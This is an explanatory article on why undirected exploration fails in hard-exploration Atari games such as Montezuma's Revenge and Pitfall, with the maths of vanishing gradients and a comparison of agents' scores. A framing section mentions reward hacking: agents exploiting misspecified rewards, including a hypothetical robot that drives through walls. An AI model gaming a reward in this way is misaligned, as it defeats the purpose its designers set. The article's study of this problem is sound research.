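# Hard-exploration Atari games and what they show about the limits of undirected exploration

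## The games, the agents and the question

Hard-exploration Atari games are Atari 2600 video games in which random variation around simple play rarely leads to a high score. Researchers use them to test reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. The best-known examples are Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, both from the early 1980s. For years, programs that had learned to play dozens of other Atari games well scored zero or close to zero on these two. Methods that gave programs extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations then raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge, and methods that saved situations and resumed exploring from them later raised scores on both games. Once programs could get further into the games, some found ways of scoring that the designers had never intended.

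### How the agents learn

The agent is the program that plays the game, and the game is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation. For Atari, the observation is usually the last few screens, which together show the direction of movement. An episode is one game from start to finish. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the reward collected over an episode. Most agents discount rewards that are further in the future. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 70 steps ahead counts for about half its value, and a reward 600 steps ahead for about 0.25%.

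Without being told which actions are right, the agent takes random actions, and if these happen to lead to a reward, training makes it more likely to repeat them (Salimans and Chen, 2018, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*). Training can do this in two main ways.

A policy-gradient method alternates between playing and adjusting. The current policy plays for a while, drawing each action at random according to its own probabilities. For every step played, the method estimates the advantage, which is how much more reward followed than the agent had expected from that situation. It then moves the network's parameters θ in the direction

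$$\hat{g} = \text{average over the sampled steps of } \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{A}\right]$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and  is the estimated advantage. A positive advantage pushes the probability of the action up and a negative one pushes it down. This is the estimator from which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start. Their own method, PPO, also removes the incentive to shift an action's probability by more than a set fraction, say 20 percent, in one round of updates.

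The average includes only steps that the agent took, so a sequence of actions it never tried adds nothing to it. Because the network shares its parameters across situations, an update can still change what the agent would do in places it has never seen, but that change isn't based on any reward from those places.

Such an agent's play varies because it samples its actions. During training, the policy tends to settle on a few actions and the variation disappears, sometimes long before the agent has found anything good. The usual countermeasure is an entropy bonus. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the policy always chooses the same one, so a small bonus for entropy keeps the probabilities spread out. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the widely used agent A3C, reports that this improved exploration by discouraging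 the policy from converging too early on a poor deterministic one. The bonus depends only on how evenly the agent spreads its choices in the current situation, not on whether those choices lead anywhere new.

A value-based agent learns to predict, for each action in each situation, the discounted reward that will follow, and mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. The standard example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN stores its experience as short records: what it saw, what it did, what reward came, what it saw next. It then draws old records at random and corrects its predictions Q towards

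$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

that is, the reward r that arrived plus the discounted value (γ is the discount factor) of the best action in the next situation s′. Repeated many times, these corrections carry a reward backwards from the step that earned it to the steps that led there. Until a first reward turns up there is nothing to carry.

An agent that always took its highest-rated action would learn little about the others. DQN therefore uses an ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and its highest-rated action otherwise. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, use a typical schedule in two variants of their agent, lowering ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first four million frames and then holding it there. The agent therefore makes one decision in a hundred at random for the remaining 98 percent of a full-length training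 run.

Sampling from the policy, with or without an entropy bonus, and ε-greedy action choice are all undirected exploration. The term goes back to Thrun in 1992, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out his definitions. Undirected methods use no knowledge gathered for the purpose of exploring. Directed methods use such knowledge, typically a record or estimate of what the agent has visited, to steer it towards what it has not. DQN stores old experience but is still undirected, because it uses the store to correct its predictions and never to decide where to go. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the effort of directed exploration can grow polynomially with the number of possible situations, while that of undirected exploration in general grows exponentially.

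### The Atari test conditions

Nearly all the results on these games come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a software framework that Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced in 2013. It runs dozens of Atari 2600 games in an emulator, gives the agent up to 18 joystick actions, and uses changes in the score as reward. The games are useful tests partly because their makers designed them for human players, not to favour any learning method. But the score is an imperfect measure. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a person would consider the point of the game.

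A frame is one screen of the game. Agents usually choose an action once every four frames and hold it in between, so a step, or one decision, normally covers four frames. Training usually lasts 200 million frames, or 50 million steps, which is about 38 days of continuous play at normal speed. Many agents also simplify the reward. DQN keeps only the reward's sign, so every gain counts as +1 and every loss as −1.

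The original console had no source of randomness, and in almost all of the games the same button presses from the start produce the same outcome every time. An agent can exploit this by memorising a good sequence of presses and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues showed this with an algorithm called the Brute, which replays the best sequence found so far with occasional random changes. On the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN. They then tested both with sticky actions, a condition in which, at each frame, the game repeats the previous action instead of the agent's new one with probability 0.25. The Brute fell to 308 points, while DQN fell only to 3,123. Memorising fails because each change of action arrives late a quarter of the time, so a sequence with twenty changes runs exactly on schedule about once in 300 attempts.

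Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions as the standard, and much, but not all, later work follows that recommendation. Some researchers also end a training episode whenever the agent loses a life, while others end it only when the game is over. Two scores for the same game can therefore come from tasks of quite different difficulty.

### Montezuma's Revenge and three other games

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, sorted the Atari games by whether local exploration such as ε-greedy is enough to find a high-scoring policy. They classed Space Invaders as easy, for example, and Pitfall as hard. Within the hard group they separated games with frequent rewards, such as Ms. Pac-Man, from seven in which rewards are rare: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. The taxonomy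 is rough, as they acknowledge. For example, they classed Skiing as easy, but it is in the "challenging set" of ten games on which Lintunen and Machado tested their agent a decade later.

In Montezuma's Revenge the player guides an explorer, Panama Joe, through an underground complex of traps. The first reward is a key in the first room. Salimans and Chen, and also Sasikumar (2017) in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, list the obstacles to reaching it. Joe starts near the top and has to climb down a ladder, jump to a hanging rope, and jump from the rope to a raised platform on the far side. He then climbs down a second ladder to the floor, walks left towards a patrolling skull, jumps over it, and climbs a third ladder to the key. He loses a life if he has a bad fall or touches the skull, and the score stays at zero until he reaches the key.

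The whole route takes about 70 decisions, by Lintunen and Machado's count. Salimans and Chen report that uniformly random play collects the key about once every half a million steps. Once he has the key, Joe must go back and open one of two doors to leave the room.

That room is one of 24 in the first level, which form a pyramid with rows of three, five, seven and nine rooms. Joe starts in the middle of the top row, and the level ends in the bottom left corner. Some rooms are dark unless he has found a torch. Lintunen and Machado explain that to finish the level, the player must collect at least three of its four keys and keep two unused until the third-to-last room, which means visiting at least 15 of the 24 rooms. An agent that opens every door as soon as it can will therefore run short of keys at the end, long after the choice that caused the shortage. The number of rooms an agent has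 reached is a useful measure of progress alongside the score, and Bellemare and colleagues read it directly from the game's memory.

Pitfall has 255 jungle screens but only 32 positive rewards, and many hazards that deduct a few points. In Venture the player starts as a defenceless dot in a maze full of goblins and must enter a room to reach the first treasure. The dot becomes an armed figure inside the room, but shooting the monsters there earns nothing by itself. Private Eye is a detective game set in streets, parks and secret passages, and just getting the gun, an important item in the case, takes about 600 correctly ordered decisions.

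*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) defines two separate reasons these games are hard. The first is sparse reward, which means that the agent must take long and precise sequences of actions, often hundreds, between one reward and the next. On the route to the first key, for example, the agent receives no reward for some 70 decisions, whether it is doing everything right or about to walk into the skull.

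Reward is deceptive when it steers an agent away from the best behaviour. Pitfall's rewards are both sparse and deceptive. A random player averages about −229 points because it keeps running into hazards and almost never finds treasure, while the human reference score is about 6,464. An agent can very easily learn to stand still, which scores zero. Given the rewards an untrained agent has collected, that is the best choice, and Ecoffet and colleagues describe agents that learned to do this or to pace back and forth near the start. Keeping only the sign of the reward makes the problem worse, because a small penalty then counts as much as a treasure.

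### The question

Reward can strengthen only behaviour that occurs in training. We call a behaviour distant if the current policy would produce it only with very small probability, however many steps it takes. A long walk down an empty corridor may be close, while a single button press is distant if the policy almost never produces it. Finishing the first level of Montezuma's Revenge is a wanted behaviour that is distant for an untrained agent. An exploit, which earns high reward in a way the designers did not intend, can be just as distant. The update rules above contain no term for what the designers wanted. Does the history of these games therefore show that training by trial and error leaves distant high-reward behaviours undiscovered, both wanted and unwanted?

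The question matters to people who worry about misspecified rewards, which fail to capture what the designer wanted. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a household robot that has to reach a coffee machine. A reward given only on arrival is sparse. A reward for getting closer is easier to learn from, but it can lead the robot into a dead end. Hand-made rewards of this kind are also a common cause of reward hacking. The robot might knock over furniture or drive through a wall because that scores best.

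If training rarely finds distant behaviour, a flaw in the reward may do no harm as long as the behaviour that exploits it is improbable enough, much as the key didn't help agents that never reached it. That would be reassuring, but the protection would come from a weakness in the training method that researchers have spent years trying to remove, and every improvement in exploration would weaken that protection.

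The limits of undirected exploration could keep agents from finding an exploit only if it is far from ordinary play. Bellemare and colleagues list eight Atari games in which plain ε-greedy exploration maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective. It is also easier to check whether agents miss intended rewards than whether they miss exploits. A person can play Montezuma's Revenge and confirm that there is a key to be missed, but nobody can list the exploits that no agent or player has ever found.

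## Why random actions miss distant rewards and rare successes teach little

An agent that explores without direction can fail on a distant reward in two ways. It may never reach the reward, which leaves nothing in its training data to learn from, or it may reach the reward occasionally but not learn to do so again. Both failures produce a score close to zero, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

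### How fast the odds shrink

Suppose that a reward comes only after N right actions in a row, and that an agent which has got as far as action i chooses it correctly with probability pᵢ. The chance that it completes the sequence is the product

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N$$

If every pᵢ has the same value p, P is p to the power N, and the agent needs 1/P attempts on average. Each extra action multiplies the number of attempts by 1/p, so the number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For a sequence of 70 actions, the agent needs about 1,600 attempts on average if p is 0.9 and about 10²¹ if p is 0.5.

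*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan et al., 2015) introduced a toy environment with this structure, called the Blind Cliffwalk. The agent must pass through n states, each with one action that moves it forward and one that ends the episode, and the only reward is at the far end. A random agent reaches it in one of every 2ⁿ episodes on average. Half of its episodes end at the first action and a quarter at the second, so an average episode lasts just under two steps, and the agent needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average to reach the first reward. That is 2,046 steps for 10 states, about 2.1 million for 20, and about 2.1 billion for 30, which is more than forty times the length of a standard Atari training run.

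Salimans and Chen apply the same reasoning to the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. They write the chance of getting it as a product of five factors:

$$p(\text{key}) = p(\text{ladder 1}) \times p(\text{rope}) \times p(\text{ladder 2}) \times p(\text{skull}) \times p(\text{ladder 3})$$

Each factor is the chance that Joe gets through one stage, starting from where he ended the previous one. Because these chances multiply, uniformly random play needs about half a million steps per key.

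This can happen even if none of the five factors is tiny. Suppose one of Joe's lives lasts 100 decisions under random play and the five stages are equally hard. Half a million steps then contain 5,000 lives, and an 18 percent success rate per stage is enough to produce about one key on average. If the next reward lay behind five more stages of the same difficulty, random play would need about 2.5 billion steps on average to reach it.

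The key is also much easier to find than one might expect from a route of 70 decisions, because many different sequences of presses will take Joe down a ladder and most moments on the route leave room for error. If only one of the 18 joystick actions were right at each decision, random play would need about 10⁸⁸ attempts. Measured in steps, the key is about as rare as the end of a Blind Cliffwalk with 18 states. The difficulty depends on how many of the decisions have to be right and how likely the current policy is to get those right.

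### Longer actions and fatal mistakes

Random exploration is inefficient partly because the agent chooses each action independently of the last. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, contrast this with human beginners, whose successive actions are strongly correlated even when they don't yet know the game. A person on a ladder, for example, presses only up and down. An agent in the random phase of ε-greedy play picks one of 18 actions at random every four frames, and on open ground its left and right moves mostly cancel out. After T random steps it is typically only about √T steps from its start, so getting 50 steps away takes around 2,500 steps.

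Suppose instead that the agent holds each random choice for k steps. In T steps it makes T/k moves, each k times as long, so its typical distance from the start grows to √(kT). With k at 10, it typically gets 50 steps away in about 250 steps. Holding also leaves fewer probabilities to multiply. If the agent must move down a ladder ten times and has a one-half chance of choosing down, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 tries when it chooses at every step, and once in two when it chooses once and holds that choice for all ten.

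An agent that holds every action for a long time loses precision and will often be unable to jump when the skull arrives. A fixed hold is therefore only a partial remedy, and the usual hold of four frames has only a mild effect. Machado and colleagues noted in 2017 that agents able to commit to a decision for an extended period still seemed to be missing. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns extended behaviours of this kind, known as options, and can reach the first key by using a handful of them in sequence. Wayfarer is a directed explorer because it trains its options to travel between regions that ordinary play rarely connects, whereas a fixed hold does not favour unfamiliar places.

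Fatal mistakes delay a random agent more than distance does. In the Blind Cliffwalk, one wrong action throws away all the agent's progress, and a random agent takes 524,286 steps on average to reach the end of a walk with N = 18 states. If a wrong action only moved the agent back one state, or left it in place when it was already at the start, the average would be N(N + 1) = 342 steps. When steps forward and back are equally likely, the expected number of steps grows with the square of the distance. It grows exponentially when any mistake is fatal, or when most of the available actions lead backwards.

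In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player's character, Joe, can pace on a platform indefinitely without harm, but losing a life erases most of his progress towards the key.

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports that sending an agent back to the start at random moments can speed up learning, though this brought no benefit in a version of its task where the agent reliably found the goal unaided. A random restart can rescue an agent that has wandered off. In the cliff walk, however, the restart interrupts an agent that was making progress, and the further the agent has got, the more progress it loses.

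### When every attempt earns the same

Now take an agent that has played M episodes and never found a reward. In its simplest form, the policy-gradient estimator weights whole episodes instead of single steps:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (R_i - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

Here Rᵢ is the total reward of episode i, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward over the M episodes. If all episodes earn the same reward, that average equals it, so every bracket is zero, the sum is zero, and the policy doesn't change.

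Dropping the baseline wouldn't help. If every episode earned the same amount c, the estimator would multiply each term by c, but the terms have an average of zero. The probabilities of all the actions in a situation add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

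The policy would change at random without improving. A policy-gradient method learns from differences in reward between attempts, and when there are none, only the entropy bonus is left to guide its updates. That bonus pushes the policy towards uniformly random play, which has the odds of success calculated above.

It might seem that this is only a problem of sample size, and that a good enough estimate of the gradient would reveal the way to the reward. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, studied what happens when an algorithm has the exact gradient, as if it had averaged over infinitely many episodes. They consider, among others, a policy that has one adjustable number θ for each pair of situation s and action a, and turns these numbers into probabilities. The effect of changing one of them on the expected discounted reward V is

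$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in situation s, with later steps discounted, and A(s, a) is the advantage of the action. On the way to a distant reward, at least one of these factors is always small. Late on the route the right action has a large advantage, but the agent is almost never there, so d(s) is tiny. At the start of the route the agent is there all the time, but the right action has hardly any advantage, because the policy will almost certainly go wrong later.

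Agarwal and colleagues prove how bad this can get on a chain of H + 2 states with four actions, only one of which leads towards the single reward at the end. They set the discount factor at H/(H + 1) and consider any policy that gives every action some chance but picks the right one less than a quarter of the time. For a long enough chain, the size of the exact gradient is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{H/4}$$

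while the policy falls short of the best possible value by at least (H + 1)/8, minus a term that is negligible for long chains. Put in H = 600 as an illustration, and the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹ although the policy is missing the equivalent of at least 75 rewards. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero. The same bound covers many of the higher derivatives, so a method that also looked at the curvature would see an almost perfectly flat landscape.

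A policy that picks the right action 24 percent of the time, which is close to uniformly random play, meets the condition of the theorem, so an entropy bonus doesn't prevent the gradient from vanishing. As Agarwal and colleagues note, the gradient can be small because the policy is nearly optimal or because it doesn't visit the advantageous states often enough. A researcher therefore can't tell from vanishing updates alone whether training has succeeded.

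The theorem covers methods that search for a better policy by following this gradient, and Agarwal and colleagues state explicitly that it does not limit all algorithms. Methods that track which states they have visited solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. Gradient methods can also succeed if training starts from a wide enough range of states. Their guarantee depends on how often the best policy visits each state divided by how often training starts there. In the chain, every episode starts at the same end, so this ratio is infinite and the guarantee provides no useful bound.

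A variant called natural policy gradient rescales the update so that d(s) cancels out. Given the exact advantage of every action in every state, it converges at a speed that doesn't depend on the number of states. But an agent learning from its own play has to estimate those advantages, and it has no direct evidence about a part of the chain it has never reached.

### What a rare success is worth

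The theory above describes agents that find nothing or that average over everything. An Atari agent trying to reach the first key falls between these cases because it occasionally finds the key. Its progress then depends on how much each discovery changes its behaviour.

Suppose a policy-gradient agent plays 16,384 steps between updates and finds a key once in half a million steps. About 3 percent of its batches will contain a key, and in such a batch, the 70 or so decisions that led to the key make up 0.4 percent of the data. The agent uses the batch for one round of updates, discards it, and on average collects about 30 more before it finds another key. Some of these later batches can undo part of what the agent learned. If it has learned to expect more reward on the route to the key, each failed attempt at the route goes worse than expected, and the update lowers the probability of the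 actions it took.

DQN keeps its experience for longer. In the settings that Schaul and colleagues describe, its memory holds the latest million steps. It makes one update for every four new steps, and each update uses 32 steps drawn at random from memory. It therefore uses each step eight times on average before discarding it. At one key per half million steps, the memory contains about two steps on which Joe picks up a key, and only about one update in 15,600 includes one of them.

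Even when random actions do reach a reward, DQN learns from it slowly. Its basic update carries the reward back one decision at a time, and only if the prediction for the following situation has already changed. If each record is used eight times in random order, the reward gets roughly eight decisions back along a 70-decision route before the records drop out of the memory. Records from other attempts that cover part of the same route would help, as would the network's ability to generalise between similar screens, but this rough count leaves out both.

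Many of the other records are useless. Hosu and Rebedea point out that in Breakout or Pong, an agent that does nothing soon loses points or the game, so it learns to avoid inactivity. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, inactivity has no penalty, and long stretches of it fill the memory. They limited training episodes to 30 seconds of play to keep such records out.

Discounting weakens the signal further. To choose well, an agent needs to detect the difference in value between acting now and wasting a step. At a discount factor of 0.99, that difference is 1 percent of the discounted reward. For a reward of 1, it is about 0.005 when the reward is 70 decisions away and 0.00002 when it is 600 away. Small errors in the network's predictions can easily exceed these differences.

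Schaul and colleagues tested how hard learning remains when the agent doesn't have to discover the reward. They used the Blind Cliffwalk, but filled the agent's memory in advance with every possible sequence of actions, so it was certain to contain the one success. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019), which repeats the set-up, reports that a walk of 16 states produces 131,070 stored steps, only one of which carries a reward. Schaul and colleagues found that drawing steps uniformly, as DQN does, took orders of magnitude more updates to learn the correct values than an ideal selection that always picked the most useful step next. The gap grew exponentially with the length of the walk.

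As a practical substitute for the ideal selection, they replay a record more often when the prediction for it was further off. This closed much of the gap on the cliff walk, and on Atari it beat uniform replay in 41 of 49 games. But it doesn't always help. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) found that prioritised replay learned no faster than uniform replay on four small standard tasks. Hosu and Rebedea, writing after prioritised replay was released, still counted Montezuma's Revenge among the games that no published deep reinforcement-learning method had managed to learn.

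### Rewards that lead the wrong way

In the cases so far, the agent has had too little information. When rewards are deceptive, as in Pitfall, it has plenty, but the information is misleading. The early episodes in which the agent moves around more also bring more penalties. Returns therefore differ between episodes, and the policy gradient isn't zero, but it favours the episodes with less movement. The agent ends up standing still even though training is working as intended.

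Many agents learn only from the sign of each reward, which makes Pitfall more discouraging to explore than its actual scores would. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the game's penalties can be as small as one point, while its treasures are worth 2,000 to 5,000. An agent learning from the actual scores could hit 2,000 one-point hazards on the way to a 2,000-point treasure and still break even, whereas an agent learning only from signs could hit just one.

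Suppose an agent that enters a new screen loses 100 points half the time and finds a treasure worth 4,000 points once in a thousand tries. The expected result is a loss of 46 points, so even an agent that received the true scores would stay put at first. Exploring would raise its expected score only once its chance of finding a treasure exceeded 1.25 percent. If the agent receives only the sign of each reward, that threshold is 50 percent.

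Deceptive rewards also affect which actions the agent tries. In Pitfall, an agent that has learned to stand still makes the movements that lead to treasure less often than a random player does, so it becomes less likely to reach the treasure as training goes on.

Penalties don't always have this effect. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* also tested a version of its task, in which a car has to get out of a valley, with a penalty of 1 on every step until the car reached the goal. Finding the goal was then no longer the bottleneck, because the agent could learn from every step. The car can't avoid the penalty by doing nothing, whereas the agent in Pitfall can avoid all penalties by standing still. Every action the car tries is penalized, so untried actions look better by comparison.

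The same trap can arise outside games. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. If its designers also reward it for avoiding damage, it may learn not to search, because at first it is much more likely to hit something than to find anyone.

Nearby gains can mislead an agent, as can nearby losses. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) tested an agent in a small game with two paths to the exit. One path offers gold coins immediately, the other is worth more in the end, and the agent can't switch after choosing. The agent found the better path on the two smallest levels, though it took several times longer on the second. On the third, larger level, it settled on the path with the easy coins.

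Such behaviour can look like an exploit. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching exercises, shows how easily poor exploration can be mistaken for one. Its agent moves around a grid that contains a goal and some pits, and falling into a pit ends the episode. When the teachers changed the reward for a pit to +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs. It could have done better even under that reward, because walking on to the goal was worth 6.38 and the pit only about 4.0. A student who missed this might conclude that the agent had correctly maximised a badly written reward. The pit was closer and ended the episode, so the agent almost never found out about the goal. Better exploration would have led it to the behaviour its designers wanted.

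### Keys that agents found and did not learn from

Salimans and Chen's figures imply that a uniformly random player would collect the first key about 100 times in a standard run of 50 million steps, or about 400 times if they counted single frames as steps. Yet Bellemare and colleagues report that DQN's average score after a full run was 0.02 with sticky actions and 0.00 without.

DQN may have found far fewer than the 100 keys that undirected exploration could have found in the time, because it plays almost at random only at the beginning. On the schedule described earlier, ε falls to 0.01 within the first million steps, when even a fully random player would find only about two keys. After that, the agent takes its highest-rated action 99 percent of the time. If it has never seen a reward, those ratings are arbitrary, and repeatedly taking the actions they favour may well cover less ground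 than acting at random.

Bellemare and colleagues provide more direct evidence that agents do find the key. They tracked which rooms their agents entered, and a refined version of DQN without a novelty bonus had entered two after 50 million frames. Joe needs the key to leave the first room, so this agent must have picked it up at least once. Its training targets also included the full return of each episode, which carries a reward back to all earlier decisions at once. The slow backward travel of reward described above therefore can't fully explain the agent's lack of progress.

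The best evidence comes from *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018), in which Oh, Guo and colleagues trained A2C, a close relative of A3C, and recorded both its average score and its best episode in every 100,000 steps. A2C often picked up the key in these best episodes. But the key is worth 100 points and A2C's final average was 5.8, so it picked up at most one key in about 17 games.

They then added a memory of past episodes. For each stored step, the method compares the discounted reward R that followed with the reward V that the agent now predicts there. If R is higher, the method raises the probability of the action taken, in proportion to the difference; otherwise it ignores the step. It replays the steps with the largest differences most often, and makes four of these updates for every ordinary one. An episode in which the agent happened to get the key therefore stays in use until V has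 risen to match the rewards that followed or the memory has discarded the episode. With this addition and no novelty bonus, the average score rose to 1,100 points in one set of experiments and 2,500 in another.

The two agents differ only in how they learn from past episodes, so A2C's failure at the first key can't be simply a failure to discover it. The addition both repeats rare successes and gives credit to every decision in the episode. The A2C agent played only five steps between updates, so a reward directly affected at most the last five decisions. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of wider credit, but both concern learning rather than discovery.

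Storing successes is not enough if the learning method then gives them little weight. Oh and colleagues also tested a version of A2C that replayed the same kind of memory with a standard correction. The correction weights each stored action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that originally took it. This version scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. They suspect the correction caused the failure, because it reduces the influence of a past success when the current policy has become less likely to repeat it.

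In Venture, by contrast, Oh and colleagues' self-imitating agent never received a reward during training, so it had no success to imitate and scored zero. Learning better from success could not have helped it, whereas an agent with a novelty bonus scored about 1,400. Undirected exploration can sometimes reach rewards in Venture, since the DQN that Bellemare and colleagues trained averaged 55 points with sticky actions.

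The two causes interact. Once the self-imitating agent could fetch the key reliably, it spent much more time in the first room with the key in hand, so the door, which had been a very distant reward, became a fairly close one that the agent was more likely to reach. Learning from one discovery can also make later ones less likely. Oh and colleagues put two apples, each worth a small reward, near the starting point of a small grid world in which the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and collect a treasure. Many agents learned to collect only the apples, and self-imitation alone did not reliably prevent this. Only the agent that combined self-imitation with a bonus for rarely visited places consistently learned to collect everything.

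An agent can therefore fail because it never finds a reward, even if it would learn from one, or because it finds a reward but learns little from it. The distinction also applies to unwanted behaviour. An exploit found once in half a million steps might barely change an agent like A2C, while an agent that replays its rare successes could learn it quickly, even if it explores no better.

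## What agents without directed exploration scored

Agents without directed exploration have scored anything from zero to above the human reference on the hard-exploration games, depending on the game, how long the agent trains and how much it learns from each reward it finds. Summaries of the field have tended to omit this variation. For example, DeepMind (2020) wrote that all deep reinforcement-learning agents had "consistently failed to score" in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing, but two years earlier an agent with no novelty bonus had averaged about 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge.

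### Early scores

DQN averaged zero on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, and later work usually used that score as its reference point. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports slightly higher scores from test games that began at positions taken from human play. A3C averaged 67 points in those games, or 41 with a form of memory added, and DQN averaged 50. The starting positions let the agents pick up points that they might never have reached from the normal start.

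Schulman and colleagues started their games normally and trained for 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual budget. Over the last 100 games of training, PPO averaged 42.0 points on Montezuma's Revenge. A2C averaged 0.0, and ACER, a related agent that also replays old experience, averaged 0.3. PPO's average covers three runs, so it scored 12,600 points in 300 games, equivalent to 126 keys at 100 points each. A random player needs about half a million steps per key, so PPO must have learned something about fetching the key in at least one run. But the result was fragile. In *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018), PPO averaged 9.0 points on the same game, and a modified version of it averaged 0.0.

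The same agents differed far more on Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a road and scores only when it reaches the other side. Bellemare and colleagues list it among seven hard games with rare rewards. A2C and ACER scored zero after 40 million frames, while PPO averaged 32.5, close to the 34 that the best agents reach. None of the three had a novelty bonus, so whether Freeway counts as a hard-exploration game depends partly on which undirected agent plays it.

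How an agent represents the screen and assigns credit can matter as much as its size. Sasikumar trained a much simpler ε-greedy agent, whose predictions were weighted sums of hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of coloured shapes. The agent also used eligibility traces, which pass a reward back to many recent decisions at once. After about 20 million frames, it had learned to fetch the first key in Montezuma's Revenge consistently. In its final evaluation after 100 million frames, it averaged 399.5 points, roughly the value of one key and one opened door. When it left the first room, it always went left, where laser beams killed it immediately, and it never learned to get past them. On Venture, it scored zero.

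### PPO with about fifty times as much play

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) contains the most informative control. The researchers tested a novelty bonus that rewarded an agent for reaching screens on which a neural network made large prediction errors, and for comparison they trained PPO on the game's own reward alone. Most of their experiments ran 128 copies of the game in parallel for a total of 1.97 billion frames, about 49 times as many as Schulman and colleagues used. All the experiments used sticky actions.

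| Game | PPO, 40 million frames (Schulman and colleagues) | PPO without a bonus, larger scale (Burda and colleagues) | PPO with the novelty bonus (Burda and colleagues) | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 737 | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 42 | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −33 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 70 | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | not tested | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
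| Venture | 0 | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, plain PPO went from almost nothing to more than half the human reference score. Burda and colleagues therefore write that the early failures on this game are "not necessarily a failure of exploration". By their count, even a random agent gets out of the first room every few million steps. It would do so only a few times in the 10 million steps of the earlier PPO runs, but on the order of a hundred times in the roughly 490 million steps of the larger experiments, which gives a learning method far more successes to work with.

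Besides the extra play, the larger experiments collected 16,384 steps for each update instead of 1,024, and the policy in the comparison had a memory. They also used a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, so a reward 600 steps away kept about 55 percent of its value instead of 0.25 percent. Burda and colleagues found that the same change in discount factor greatly improved the score of the agent with the bonus. They did not vary these conditions one at a time for plain PPO, so its 2,497 points can't be attributed to any one of them.

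Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues report in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that some of PPO's plateaus have causes other than poor exploration, which is another reason to be careful about blaming exploration when PPO stops improving. On a benchmark where an earlier PPO agent had stalled after five billion steps, their agent kept improving long past that point once they increased the number of parallel environments and adjusted the other settings to match.

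Agents without an exploration bonus often seem to stop improving at a score of about 2,500 on Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues list three other methods that reliably reach this score, including the self-imitation of Oh and colleagues. But averages can hide large differences between runs, because the score depends heavily on a few early choices, such as whether the agent learns to go left or right from the first room.

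Scale helped little on three of the other games. Plain PPO still scored zero on Venture and Pitfall, and it scored 105 points on Private Eye, compared with 70 after a small fraction of the play. Several unrelated agents have also finished with around 100 points on Private Eye, which suggests that they all learned to collect only the same small reward near the start.

A robotics experiment in Ecoffet and colleagues' *First return, then explore* is a clearer example of an agent failing to discover a reward. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it on a particular shelf, and it was rewarded only for success. PPO never found the reward in a billion frames of training, whereas Go-Explore, which resumes exploring from saved situations, did.

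### Adding bonuses to a stronger agent

When a new method combines a novelty bonus with a better learning algorithm and a longer training run, it's unclear which of them raised the score. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* by training every method with the same agent for 200 million frames, with sticky actions.

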